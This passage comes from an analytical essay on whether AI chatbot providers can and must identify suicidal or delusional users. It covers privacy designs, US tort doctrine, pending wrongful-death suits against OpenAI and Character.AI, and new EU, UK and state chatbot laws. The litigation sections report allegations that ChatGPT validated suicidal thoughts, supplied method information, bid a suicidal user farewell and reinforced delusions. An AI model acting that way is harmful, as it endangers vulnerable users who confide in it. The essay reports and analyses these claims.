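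The settings in the Urania tests also give weaker guarantees than their labels suggest. The total ε across all the steps is about 5 for the setting labelled "high privacy" and about 17 for the loosest. At ε = 5, the limit allows a suspicion of 0.15% to rise to 18%, and at ε = 17 it rules out almost nothing. These are worst cases, and Google found little leakage when it tested the system with a simulated attack. The limit also applies to each conversation separately, so for a user with 20 conversations in the data, ε = 0.1 becomes ε = 2, and the same suspicion could rise to 1.1%.

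The differential privacy guarantee covers only the published output, so it doesn't prevent the provider from finding someone. To measure quality, Urania kept a record of which description each conversation belonged to, and it warns that releasing this record would violate differential privacy. Any provider that stores the conversations could make such a record or search the conversations directly. Doing so might break the provider's promises about the stored data, even though the guarantee would still hold for the published output.

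### When the provider keeps or sees nothing

Some business customers pay for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's replies. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's support for this with Anthropic's requirement that businesses using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models accept 30 days of storage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then discarding it isn't enough. Distress can also develop over many sessions. Moore and colleagues found delusions that built up over months, and 30 days of records would capture only part of that.

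Both companies have since designed systems that look for misuse without showing conversations to their staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks across related exchanges, with OpenAI's employees receiving only the category and severity of an alert. Under Anthropic's system, customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and they receive the alerts. The provider's software can therefore process conversations that its employees can't see, while the customer can read them. A university, for example, may know which student wrote a message.

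Anthropic's system looks for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and stolen credentials. Software that can report a severe cyber risk without revealing the conversation could presumably report a severe suicide risk too. But these arrangements are for businesses, and they don't hide ordinary ChatGPT users from OpenAI.

Zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review, because the law requires the company to report such material. It could add another exception for suicidal messages, but it would have to tell its customers, who chose the service because it kept nothing.

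Encryption can make conversations even harder for a provider to read. heise online's *Confer* reports on a chatbot from the founder of the messaging app Signal, in which the keys stay on the user's device and the operator can't read the chats. To find a suicidal user, the operator would have to change the software to expose the keys or the text, which would break the promise it uses to sell the service. If people run a model entirely on their own machines, its developer receives nothing unless it adds code to send conversations back. The developer can't count suicidal users either, though it can still train the model to respond well to them. A provider that has chosen either design really doesn't know who these users are, though critics may argue that it shouldn't have chosen a design that keeps it from knowing.

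### Reasons not to look

A provider that could identify its vulnerable users may have good reasons not to. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some people may find even aggregate analysis invasive and lose trust in AI assistants. Identifying individual users would be harder to defend than aggregate analysis.

Others could also misuse the ability to identify users. An employee might look up a former partner, or a marketing team might target lonely users who are likely to keep paying. Tamkin and colleagues propose to limit misuse through access controls, collecting as little data as possible, and rules on how long to keep it. They also wrote in 2024 that Clio didn't support analysis by geography. By October 2026 Anthropic was using Clio to publish figures for conversations in the United States. A national percentage doesn't expose anyone, but the change shows that a missing feature is weak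 protection, because the company can add it later.

Privacy and civil liberties experts whom Anthropic consulted about Clio also raised the question of government access to data. If a provider compiles a list of suicidal users, the police, an immigration agency or a parent in a custody case might try to obtain it. Not making the list removes only part of this risk, because a court could order the provider to hand over the stored conversations, which the authorities could search themselves. Deleting the conversations protects users better. A provider that keeps every conversation but cites government demands as its reason for not looking for these users should explain why it hasn't deleted more.

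### Whether monitoring makes users less candid

If fear of being monitored stops people from telling a chatbot that they are suicidal, they lose whatever help it could have given them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 after confiding her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her death is an argument for outreach, since nobody else knew, but also for caution, because she might have told ChatGPT less if she had expected it to alert someone.

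Little direct evidence exists on how monitoring affects what people disclose. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, gave ten computer science students tasks such as drafting emails and summarising text in a copy of ChatGPT. In the first session, the students showed little concern for privacy. In the second, a panel warned them when a message contained names, addresses or similar details and offered to disguise those details, and the students protected more information. A reminder can evidently change what people type. But every student had the panel second, it gave them tools as well as a warning, and the personal details came from the task materials, so the study can't show what a person in crisis would do.

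Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Participants mistakenly believed that laws protecting conversations with a licensed therapist, such as the health privacy law HIPAA, also covered their chats. They also tended to think emotional disclosures needed less protection than financial or location data. Some users are therefore candid with chatbots because they wrongly think the law protects their chats, and they could quickly learn otherwise from a widely reported police visit to a user's home.

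A rough calculation shows why the size of the effect matters. Let h be the average benefit of in-conversation help to a suicidal user who confides in the chatbot, o the extra benefit of outreach, and d the share of these users who would stop confiding if they knew about the outreach. Leaving aside the harm from false alarms, outreach does more good than harm only if

(1 − d)(h + o) > h, which means o/h > d/(1 − d)

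If 5% of these users fell silent, outreach would have to add a little over 5% to the benefit the others get from in-conversation help to make up for the loss. If half fell silent, outreach would have to double that benefit.

Neither study measures d, but a provider could estimate it. It could show a randomly chosen group of users a more prominent notice of its existing policy on human review, then compare what share of each group disclosed suicidal thoughts. The policy would have to be the same for everyone, so that the experiment misled nobody.

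### Questions for a reviewer

When a provider tells a regulator or a court that it couldn't identify its users, the reviewer should ask what exactly stood in the way. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* recommends asking where a company stores data, how long it keeps the data, and what it does with them. To tell inability from choice, a reviewer should also ask:

- Does the analysis use account identifiers at any stage? A provider can't calculate a rate per weekly user, or require a minimum number of accounts in each group, without them.
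- Has the provider traced results to accounts for other purposes? If it does so to catch spammers, it should explain why it doesn't do so for people at risk of suicide.
- Who can read the conversations? The answer may differ for research analysts, safety staff, automated systems and business customers.
- What would it take to find one user today? A database query that needs a manager's approval is a very different obstacle from an encryption key that only the user holds.
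- When did the provider delete the conversations or the link to accounts, and why? Routine deletion after 30 days is easier to defend than a purge in the week after an alarming finding.
- If the provider relies on differential privacy, what is its total ε, does the guarantee protect a conversation or a whole user, and does the provider still hold the original text?
- Which promise would the provider break by looking, and has it ever asked users whether they would want to be found?

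## What negligence and product liability law require

A provider that could trace its vulnerable users but doesn't may not be breaking any law. A person who sues for negligence in the United States must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and injured them by failing to take reasonable care. Judges decide whether a duty existed, and many suits over a failure to help end when the judge finds none. Product liability law instead covers injuries from defective products, and most of the families suing AI companies make both kinds of claim. California law matters most, because OpenAI is based in San Francisco and many of the families have sued there.

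### No general duty to rescue

The common law doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger, so a strong swimmer who watches someone drown owes the family nothing. French and German criminal law punishes people who could safely help someone in danger but choose not to. But even those laws concern a particular person in danger, and a provider that knows only what percentage of its users are vulnerable would argue that it knew of no such person.

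The rule that people generally have no duty to rescue others shields bystanders from liability, but it does not cover people who create the danger. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California starts from the principle that everyone must take ordinary care not to injure others. It allows exceptions only after weighing several factors. The most important is how foreseeable the harm was. Others include how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to the harm and how much a duty would burden the defendant and the community.

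A year earlier, in *Weirum v. RKO General*, the same court had upheld a verdict against a Los Angeles radio station that offered cash to the first listener to reach a roving disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road, killing him. Because the station had created the danger, it owed care to every motorist in the area, even though it couldn't identify them. If a chatbot encouraged a user to kill himself, his family will compare the provider to the radio station, but if he was already suicidal and the chatbot did nothing to make him worse, the provider will compare itself to the swimmer.

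Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law that courts often follow, people who realise that something they did earlier has created an unreasonable risk must take reasonable care to stop it from causing harm. A provider that learns that a model it has released feeds delusions therefore can't justify leaving it running on the grounds that the release seemed sensible at the time. However, courts have applied this rule cautiously.

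A duty to help can also come from a special relationship, such as those between hospitals and patients or jailers and prisoners. California's courts have added universities, which must protect students from foreseeable violence during class activities. They haven't settled whether an AI provider has such a relationship with its users. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to find one between a website and a man who died from drugs he had bought through another user. It reasoned that the site had only helped people communicate, whatever they chose to discuss. That reasoning applies less well to a chatbot provider, because its own software writes the replies.

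A provider can take on a duty by offering help. Suppose it promises to alert parents when a child writes about suicide, and the parents stop checking the child's phone. If the alert never arrives, the parents can argue that they relied on the promise. The provider could then be in a weaker legal position than a rival that had promised nothing.

### Tarasoff and Thompson

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained Poddar but let him go because they thought he was rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

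The court held in *Tarasoff* that a therapist who decides, or by professional standards should have decided, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning the victim or telling the police. The therapists' relationship with their patient, Poddar, was enough to create a duty to his intended victim, Tatiana Tarasoff, although she wasn't their patient. The police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, so they had no duty to warn her.

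The American Psychiatric Association had objected that predictions of violence are wrong more often than right, and the defendants had argued that patients would stop confiding in their therapists. AI providers can raise both objections today. The court took both objections seriously but thought that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings, provided that therapists disclosed only what they had to. Justice Mosk agreed that the case could proceed, but only because these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He doubted that any professional standard could show when a therapist *should* have predicted violence.

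In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a juvenile offender to his mother's home, knowing he had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, without saying which one. Within a day he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The California Supreme Court held, by five votes to two, that the county had no duty to warn the neighbours, the police or the mother.

The majority gave practical reasons. California had about 315,000 people on probation, and the public would stop listening if officials announced every vague threat. Parents already told their children to beware of strangers, and the police had no duty to act on a warning. The majority also borrowed an example in which 100 people in 100,000 will kill. A test that is 95% accurate would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of the people flagged would kill. The majority said a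 duty might still exist if an offender threatened a readily identifiable person or group whom officials could effectively warn.

Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He thought that not knowing the victim's name affected which precautions were reasonable, but not whether the county had to take any. He pointed out that a doctor must tell a patient not to drive on certain medication, even though the doctor can't know which pedestrian the patient might hit. The county could have told the mother, who might have kept her son away from small children. The false-alarm example came from an argument about locking people up, and a warning does far less damage than confinement does to someone who turns out to be harmless.

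### When the user is the person in danger

A provider could compare its 0.15% of weekly users to the neighbourhood children in *Thompson*, since it doesn't know which of them will come to harm. But most of the majority's practical reasons apply poorly to the provider, because the county could protect the children only by contacting outsiders, while the provider can help its users during the conversation. One of the majority's worries still applies, since users who see a helpline number after every sad remark may learn to ignore it.

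A duty to warn would do little for a suicidal user, who already knows about the danger. A duty to take reasonable care would protect him better, but California's courts have been reluctant to impose one outside medicine. In *Bellah v. Greenberg* (1978), an appeals court held that *Tarasoff* didn't require a psychiatrist to tell parents that their daughter might kill herself. The psychiatrist could still be liable for failing to treat her with reasonable care.

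*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) involved a relationship closer to the one between a chatbot and its user. Kenneth Nally, 24, talked to pastors at his church who knew that he had recently attempted suicide. After he died, his parents sued because the pastors hadn't sent him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to do so, even though they knew of the danger. The court feared that liability would discourage people from offering counsel.

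A provider can argue that, like the pastors in *Nally*, it offers conversation and doesn't claim to treat anyone. I think the comparison is weak because the pastors were giving their time to a member of their church, while the provider sells a service, controls its model's replies and may earn more when people use it heavily. Still, *Nally* is an obstacle to any claim that rests only on what a provider knew. Liability might also lead a provider to block its model from discussing distress at all, which would leave some users with nobody to talk to.

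If a court did extend *Tarasoff* to these users, it would have to decide how hard the provider must look for them. A footnote in that opinion says it may be unreasonable to make a therapist investigate who the victim is, but that sometimes a moment's thought will reveal it. By that reasoning, a court could more easily require the provider to look up the account behind one flagged conversation than to search a year of unlabelled transcripts for clues.

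### Product liability needs no names

The maker of a ladder owes a safe design to everyone who can be expected to climb it, even if it doesn't know who they are. Product liability is therefore a much better fit than the law of rescue when a provider knows how many of its users are vulnerable but not which ones. If a provider knows that some of its users are suicidal, those users are foreseeable, and it has to design for them too.

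California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents of Adam Raine argue that ChatGPT fails this test. The second test weighs a design's risks against its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Aggregate analysis could help either side, since it can show how many people a feature harms and how many it helps.

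A provider may argue that a chatbot isn't a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people nearly died after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that product liability didn't cover the ideas in a book. Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases therefore attack features such as flattery, simulated affection and weak age checks, rather than the ideas in the replies. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive leaves less room for this dispute because it expressly treats software as a product. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

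### Warning users after release

Providers often discover dangers after a product has reached the public. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) says a seller must issue a warning after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. It sets four conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
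2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. The seller can communicate the warning effectively, and the people who receive it can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving the warning.

A count of suicidal users doesn't meet the first condition, because it isn't evidence that the product endangers them. A trial in which one model left more people in crisis than another would be much better evidence. OpenAI's finding that worsening mood often accompanied bad replies is stronger evidence than the count but weaker than such a trial would be.

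An AI provider that can't tell which users are vulnerable can still put a notice in every account, so the second condition is a weaker defence than it seems. A carmaker that finds a fault in its brakes writes to every registered owner without knowing whose brakes will fail. The provider needs to identify the vulnerable users only if the warning would be useless or harmful to everyone else. Whether users are unaware of the risk is less clear. Many will have read about chatbots and delusions, but a person who believes that a chatbot is sentient may not realise that those reports apply to him.

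The third condition is hard to meet for the same person. The notice will reach him, but he may not believe it, or he may ask the chatbot whether it is true. A warning to all users might still work through friends and relatives who read it. The fourth condition is easy to meet for a short notice, which costs almost nothing to send, though people will stop reading the notices if a provider sends one every week.

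Some states impose no duty to warn after a sale, and the Restatement is only persuasive until a state's courts adopt it. The Restatement also sets a higher bar for requiring recalls than warnings, because recalls are expensive. That reasoning hardly applies to a hosted chatbot, which the provider can quickly change for every user. The provider also keeps supplying the product, so a plaintiff can argue that each new conversation comes under the ordinary duty to provide a safe design.

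### What an aggregate finding can prove

An aggregate finding is strongest as proof that a harm was foreseeable. Once a provider has measured how often its model reinforces delusions, it can hardly argue that the next case was unforeseeable. Families suing social media companies have used the companies' internal research in the same way.

However, the finding has to concern the harm at issue in the suit. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the estate's federal suit in favour of related state cases. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be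 halted*, one of his reasons was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, and the risk of self-harm may differ from the risk to other people. OpenAI's count of suicidal users would therefore be weak evidence that it foresaw a murder.

Adam Raine died in April 2025, six months before OpenAI published its estimate, so his parents can't use the estimate alone to prove what the company knew when he died. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's investigations team wasn't yet looking for distress that spring. But the company had published a study in March that used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and the parents allege that its moderation software was already flagging messages about self-harm, including their son's. They can also argue that OpenAI *should* have known more than it did, which is enough for negligence.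 This reduces a provider's incentive to avoid looking for distress but doesn't remove it, since a jury will find a memo showing what the company knew more persuasive than an argument about research it should have done.

A provider may also worry that fixing a problem will be seen as admitting fault. California doesn't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, but its courts allow such evidence in strict liability cases, where the plaintiff doesn't have to prove negligence. The restriction in negligence cases may not cover the internal analysis that led to the improvement.

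An aggregate finding can also help show that the provider was careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reduced carelessness to a comparison. A defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a safer model would prevent 20 deaths a year, and a court valued each life at $10 million. The provider should adopt it if the burden is below $200 million a year. That burden includes anything other users lose, such as useful answers about medicine that the safer model refuses to give. The comparison requires an estimate of how many deaths the change would prevent, which a count of distressed users can't provide.

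### Proving that the product caused a death

Evidence that a model harms people in general doesn't show that it harmed a particular person. Take the trial described earlier, in which two groups of a million users produce 1,500 and 1,800 flagged cases. If every flag is real and the model only adds cases, the worse model caused 300 of the 1,800. For any one of them, the chance that the model was responsible follows from the relative risk, R, which is the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other:

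probability of causation = (R − 1) / R

Here R is 1.2, so the probability is about 17%. A plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not, which statistics alone can do only if R is above 2. A federal appeals court used this reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), a case about birth defects and a drug for morning sickness. If plaintiffs had only statistics, a provider could therefore cause hundreds of crises and win every individual suit.

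Plaintiffs usually have transcripts. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* quotes from the last conversation of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who told ChatGPT at about four in the morning that it was time to end his life, and the chatbot replied with a farewell. A jury can read that reply and judge its effect on him, which it can't do from a group statistic such as relative risk.

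A user's pre-existing illness doesn't excuse the provider either. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, reports a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. Under a long-standing rule, defendants must take their victims as they find them, so if ChatGPT did wrongfully worsen his condition, OpenAI can't avoid liability by showing that a healthier man would have been unharmed.

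Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own decision, which breaks the chain of causation. A California appeals court set out the main exceptions in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A negligent defendant may be liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that led to an uncontrollable impulse to die, but not if the person understood the act and could have chosen otherwise. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

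These exceptions help explain how lawyers draft their complaints. According to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, Shamblin's family alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness as well as his death. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems, may find the first exception harder to use. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, says that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering and death was freedom. OpenAI could argue that he chose to end his life. His lawyers can point to his age, and in their new suits they also allege deliberate encouragement of suicide, which would invoke the rule on intended harm.

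The rule is different where the defendant had a duty to prevent suicide. A psychiatric hospital can't escape liability by arguing that the patient chose to die. If courts decide that AI providers owe suicidal users a similar duty, the argument that the user chose freely will be much weaker.

### Where the chatbot cases stand

By early December 2026, no court had held a chatbot provider liable at trial for a user's suicide. Judges had ruled on whether and where cases could proceed, but almost everything the plaintiffs said was still an allegation.

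| Suit | What the company allegedly knew | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Dangers built into the chatbot | Settled after most claims survived a motion to dismiss |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Dangers of the design, and flags on one user's messages | No ruling on liability |
| Soelberg estate | ChatGPT's tendency to feed delusions | Proceeding in federal court |
| Tumbler Ridge families | One account flagged for gun violence | No ruling on liability |
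| Florida and eight other states | Dangers that contradicted public claims of safety | No ruling on liability |

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) lists product liability, negligence and wrongful death among her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, and treated the app as a product so far as they concerned its design. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she didn't decide whether the app had caused the death.

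According to Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, the judge also accepted that the complaint sufficiently alleged Google's actual knowledge of harms inherent in the product. Google had allegedly helped launch the app. The allegation did not depend on Google knowing about Sewell himself, so the decision is the closest thing to a ruling on aggregate knowledge. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegation was true, and other courts do not have to follow the decision.

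*Raine* involves both kinds of knowledge. The law firm Anderson Kill summarises the parents' case as strict liability and negligence claims, based on replies that validated their son's suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. The parents also allege that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, the company knew more than the percentage of its users at risk, because its software had repeatedly flagged one particular user, and nobody acted. OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer to the complaint, it said that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, had broken its terms of use and had received more than 100 suggestions to seek help.

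In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The plaintiffs include people who survived. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Frances and Pierre (2026), two psychiatrists, note that plaintiffs suing OpenAI call the outcomes predictable results of deliberate design choices. These claims depend mainly on what OpenAI knew about its product.

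Tech Justice Law expects three later suits to join the coordinated proceeding: Habib's case and two others from October, both by people who say that ChatGPT made them psychotic. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published on 1 December, describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. KQED reports that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of Habib's sessions. A classifier designed to detect explicit suicidal plans could easily miss such conversations, so his family's case may depend on what OpenAI knew about teenagers in general.

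The Tumbler Ridge suits are almost the reverse. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in British Columbia filed seven suits in April 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but hadn't told the authorities. Edelson (2026), the families' law firm, alleges that the company knew eight months before the attack. New suits filed in September allege that public relations officials overruled the safety team's recommendation to report the account. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this description of its decisions.

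If the shooter named no target, OpenAI can cite *Thompson*. The families can answer that OpenAI knew which account was dangerous, and that the police could more easily have investigated one person than protected every child in a neighbourhood. OpenAI is already making a similar defence in Florida, where a woman has sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

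State attorneys general can sue without building a case around one account. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states cite whistleblowers to argue that the company should have known of the dangers. These claims rest largely on consumer protection statutes, so the states can focus on whether OpenAI misled the public rather than on what caused one person's death. An internal finding that contradicted the company's advertising would be valuable evidence.

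### Free speech and Section 230

Providers also argue that the First Amendment protects what their chatbots write. They can cite *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne. The court held that the songs were protected speech and that Osbourne and his record company owed the young man no duty. But unlike a song, which is the same for every listener, a chatbot replies to one person and may do so seconds after he has said that he wants to die.

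Plaintiffs can answer a First Amendment defence with *Weirum*, in which a radio station's broadcast wasn't treated as harmless just because it consisted of words. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway said she wasn't prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow in the Florida State University litigation has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct. The defence is weakest against claims about age checks or a failure to act on an alert, since a court could require age checks or a response to alerts without dictating what the model may say.

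Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It has protected social media companies from many suits over users' posts. A chatbot composes its own replies, so its provider will find it harder to show that someone else provided the information. The provider can still argue that the model only reworks other people's text and the user's prompts.

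Section 230 may offer even less protection to a provider that kept quiet about a known danger. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that the owner of a modelling website knew two men were using it to find and rape women, and failed to warn her. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't bar her claim, because the company could have posted a warning based on what it knew without removing or editing anyone's posts. The court didn't decide whether California law required the company to warn her. A user who sued a provider for hiding an aggregate finding could make the same argument against Section 230, but would still have to prove that the provider owed a duty.

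## What statutes, regulators and privacy law require

In 2025 and 2026, several legislatures created duties that judges had been slow to recognise. The largest services must study risks to groups of users, and companies that run chatbots must prepare for suicidal messages before any arrive. A few reporting duties begin only when a provider learns something about a particular person. Privacy law restricts how the provider may identify that person.

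### Duties to study a group

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines, comes closest to regulating aggregate findings directly. Article 34 requires the largest services to assess the "systemic risks" that stem from their design, functioning or use. They must do so every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The listed risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires the services to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Its examples include redesigning the service and testing its algorithms, and a provider can do both without knowing any user's name.

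These articles apply to a service only after the European Commission designates it, and a service must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to be designated. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a "Very Large Online Search Engine" on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, but a user who confides in ChatGPT may not be searching for anything. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the search function's EU users at 159.1 million, only part of ChatGPT's audience there. They think the chat function might count as a "related system", which Article 34 also covers, but the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. OpenAI would have trouble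 separating search from chat, because users get both kinds of answer in the same window. If the Commission accepted the separation, many of the conversations behind the 0.15% estimate could fall outside the risk assessment.

Where Article 34 applies, a provider is responsible for assessing risks even if it has never counted its vulnerable users. The assessment must be diligent, which is hard to achieve for mental well-being without measuring how many users show signs of crisis and how the model responds to them. The provider must keep the supporting documents for three years and pay for an independent audit every year, and vetted outside researchers can request data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. OpenAI could argue that most distressed users were distressed before they opened ChatGPT, but it would still have to assess whether the model makes their distress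 worse.

Article 8 of the DSA rules out any general obligation to monitor what users send or store. This is compatible with Article 34 because a provider can estimate a rate from a sample. If 0.1% of users are in crisis, a random sample of 250,000 users will usually give an estimate between 0.088% and 0.112%, ignoring classifier errors.

The EU's AI Act also prohibits companies from offering AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the provider didn't intend the distortion. A provider whose own analysis shows that its model keeps mentally ill users talking in ways that hurt them therefore couldn't defend itself just by denying intent. A regulator would still have to show that the model "exploits" their illness.

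The UK's Online Safety Act requires search services, and services where users share content, to assess the risk of illegal content. Services that children are likely to use must also assess the risk of content that harms them, including content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search multiple websites or let users share the output with others. Chatbots that do neither were largely outside the Act, and in February 2026 the government said it would close that gap. Even then, the Act has no general category for adults' mental well-being, and a chatbot that flatters an adult into a delusion may produce nothing illegal.

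Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) doesn't regulate chatbots, but its 2021 guidance for banks and insurers is the most developed example of a duty that begins with a group of customers rather than identified individuals. The FCA defines vulnerable customers as people whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't take appropriate care. It expects firms to understand the nature and scale of vulnerability among their customers, design products and communications accordingly, train staff, and check whether vulnerable customers fare worse than others. The FCA estimated that 27.7 million British adults, just over half, had some characteristic of vulnerability in October 2020, which is too many for a bank to address by flagging a few accounts.

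Under the guidance, firms should also make it easy for customers to disclose their needs. An AI provider could do this with a setting where users can say, for example, that they have bipolar disorder and want the model to be careful about encouraging grand plans. The provider could then identify the users who had asked for extra care.

### Duties that come with running a chatbot

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, Eichen and Leong (*Adam's Law*, 2026) expect SB 243 to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

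The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company that offers a companion chatbot to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The company must also publish details of the protocol. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) directs readers to a protocol for Claude. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

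From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many referrals their chatbots made. The reports must not contain identifiers or personal information, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from them. These figures will be hard to interpret because they count referrals, not people. A provider with an oversensitive classifier could report more referrals than a rival whose users were at greater risk.

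An earlier version of the bill would have produced better data. According to a July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, it required providers to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user or the chatbot raised them, and to submit to regular outside audits. The final law dropped both requirements. It does require evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, but the annual report may include only referral counts and descriptions of protocols, so a provider can comply fully without disclosing its estimate of how many users are suicidal.

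New York's law took effect two months before California's and covers fewer products. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. A general-purpose provider could argue that the law doesn't cover its chatbot because the chatbot rarely asks about feelings unprompted or is sold as a work tool.

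Other states followed in 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a mid-year overview, lists eleven states with such laws and reports that every law requires a response to suicidal users. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes how the California, Oregon and Washington laws differ.

| Law | In force | What must follow a suicidal message | Published figures | Who can sue |
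|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | A referral | None required | Attorney general |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | A referral | Yearly referrals, from 2027 | Injured users |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | A referral, then further intervention if the user continues | Yearly referrals | Injured users |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | A referral, including for eating disorders | Yearly referrals | Users, under consumer protection law |

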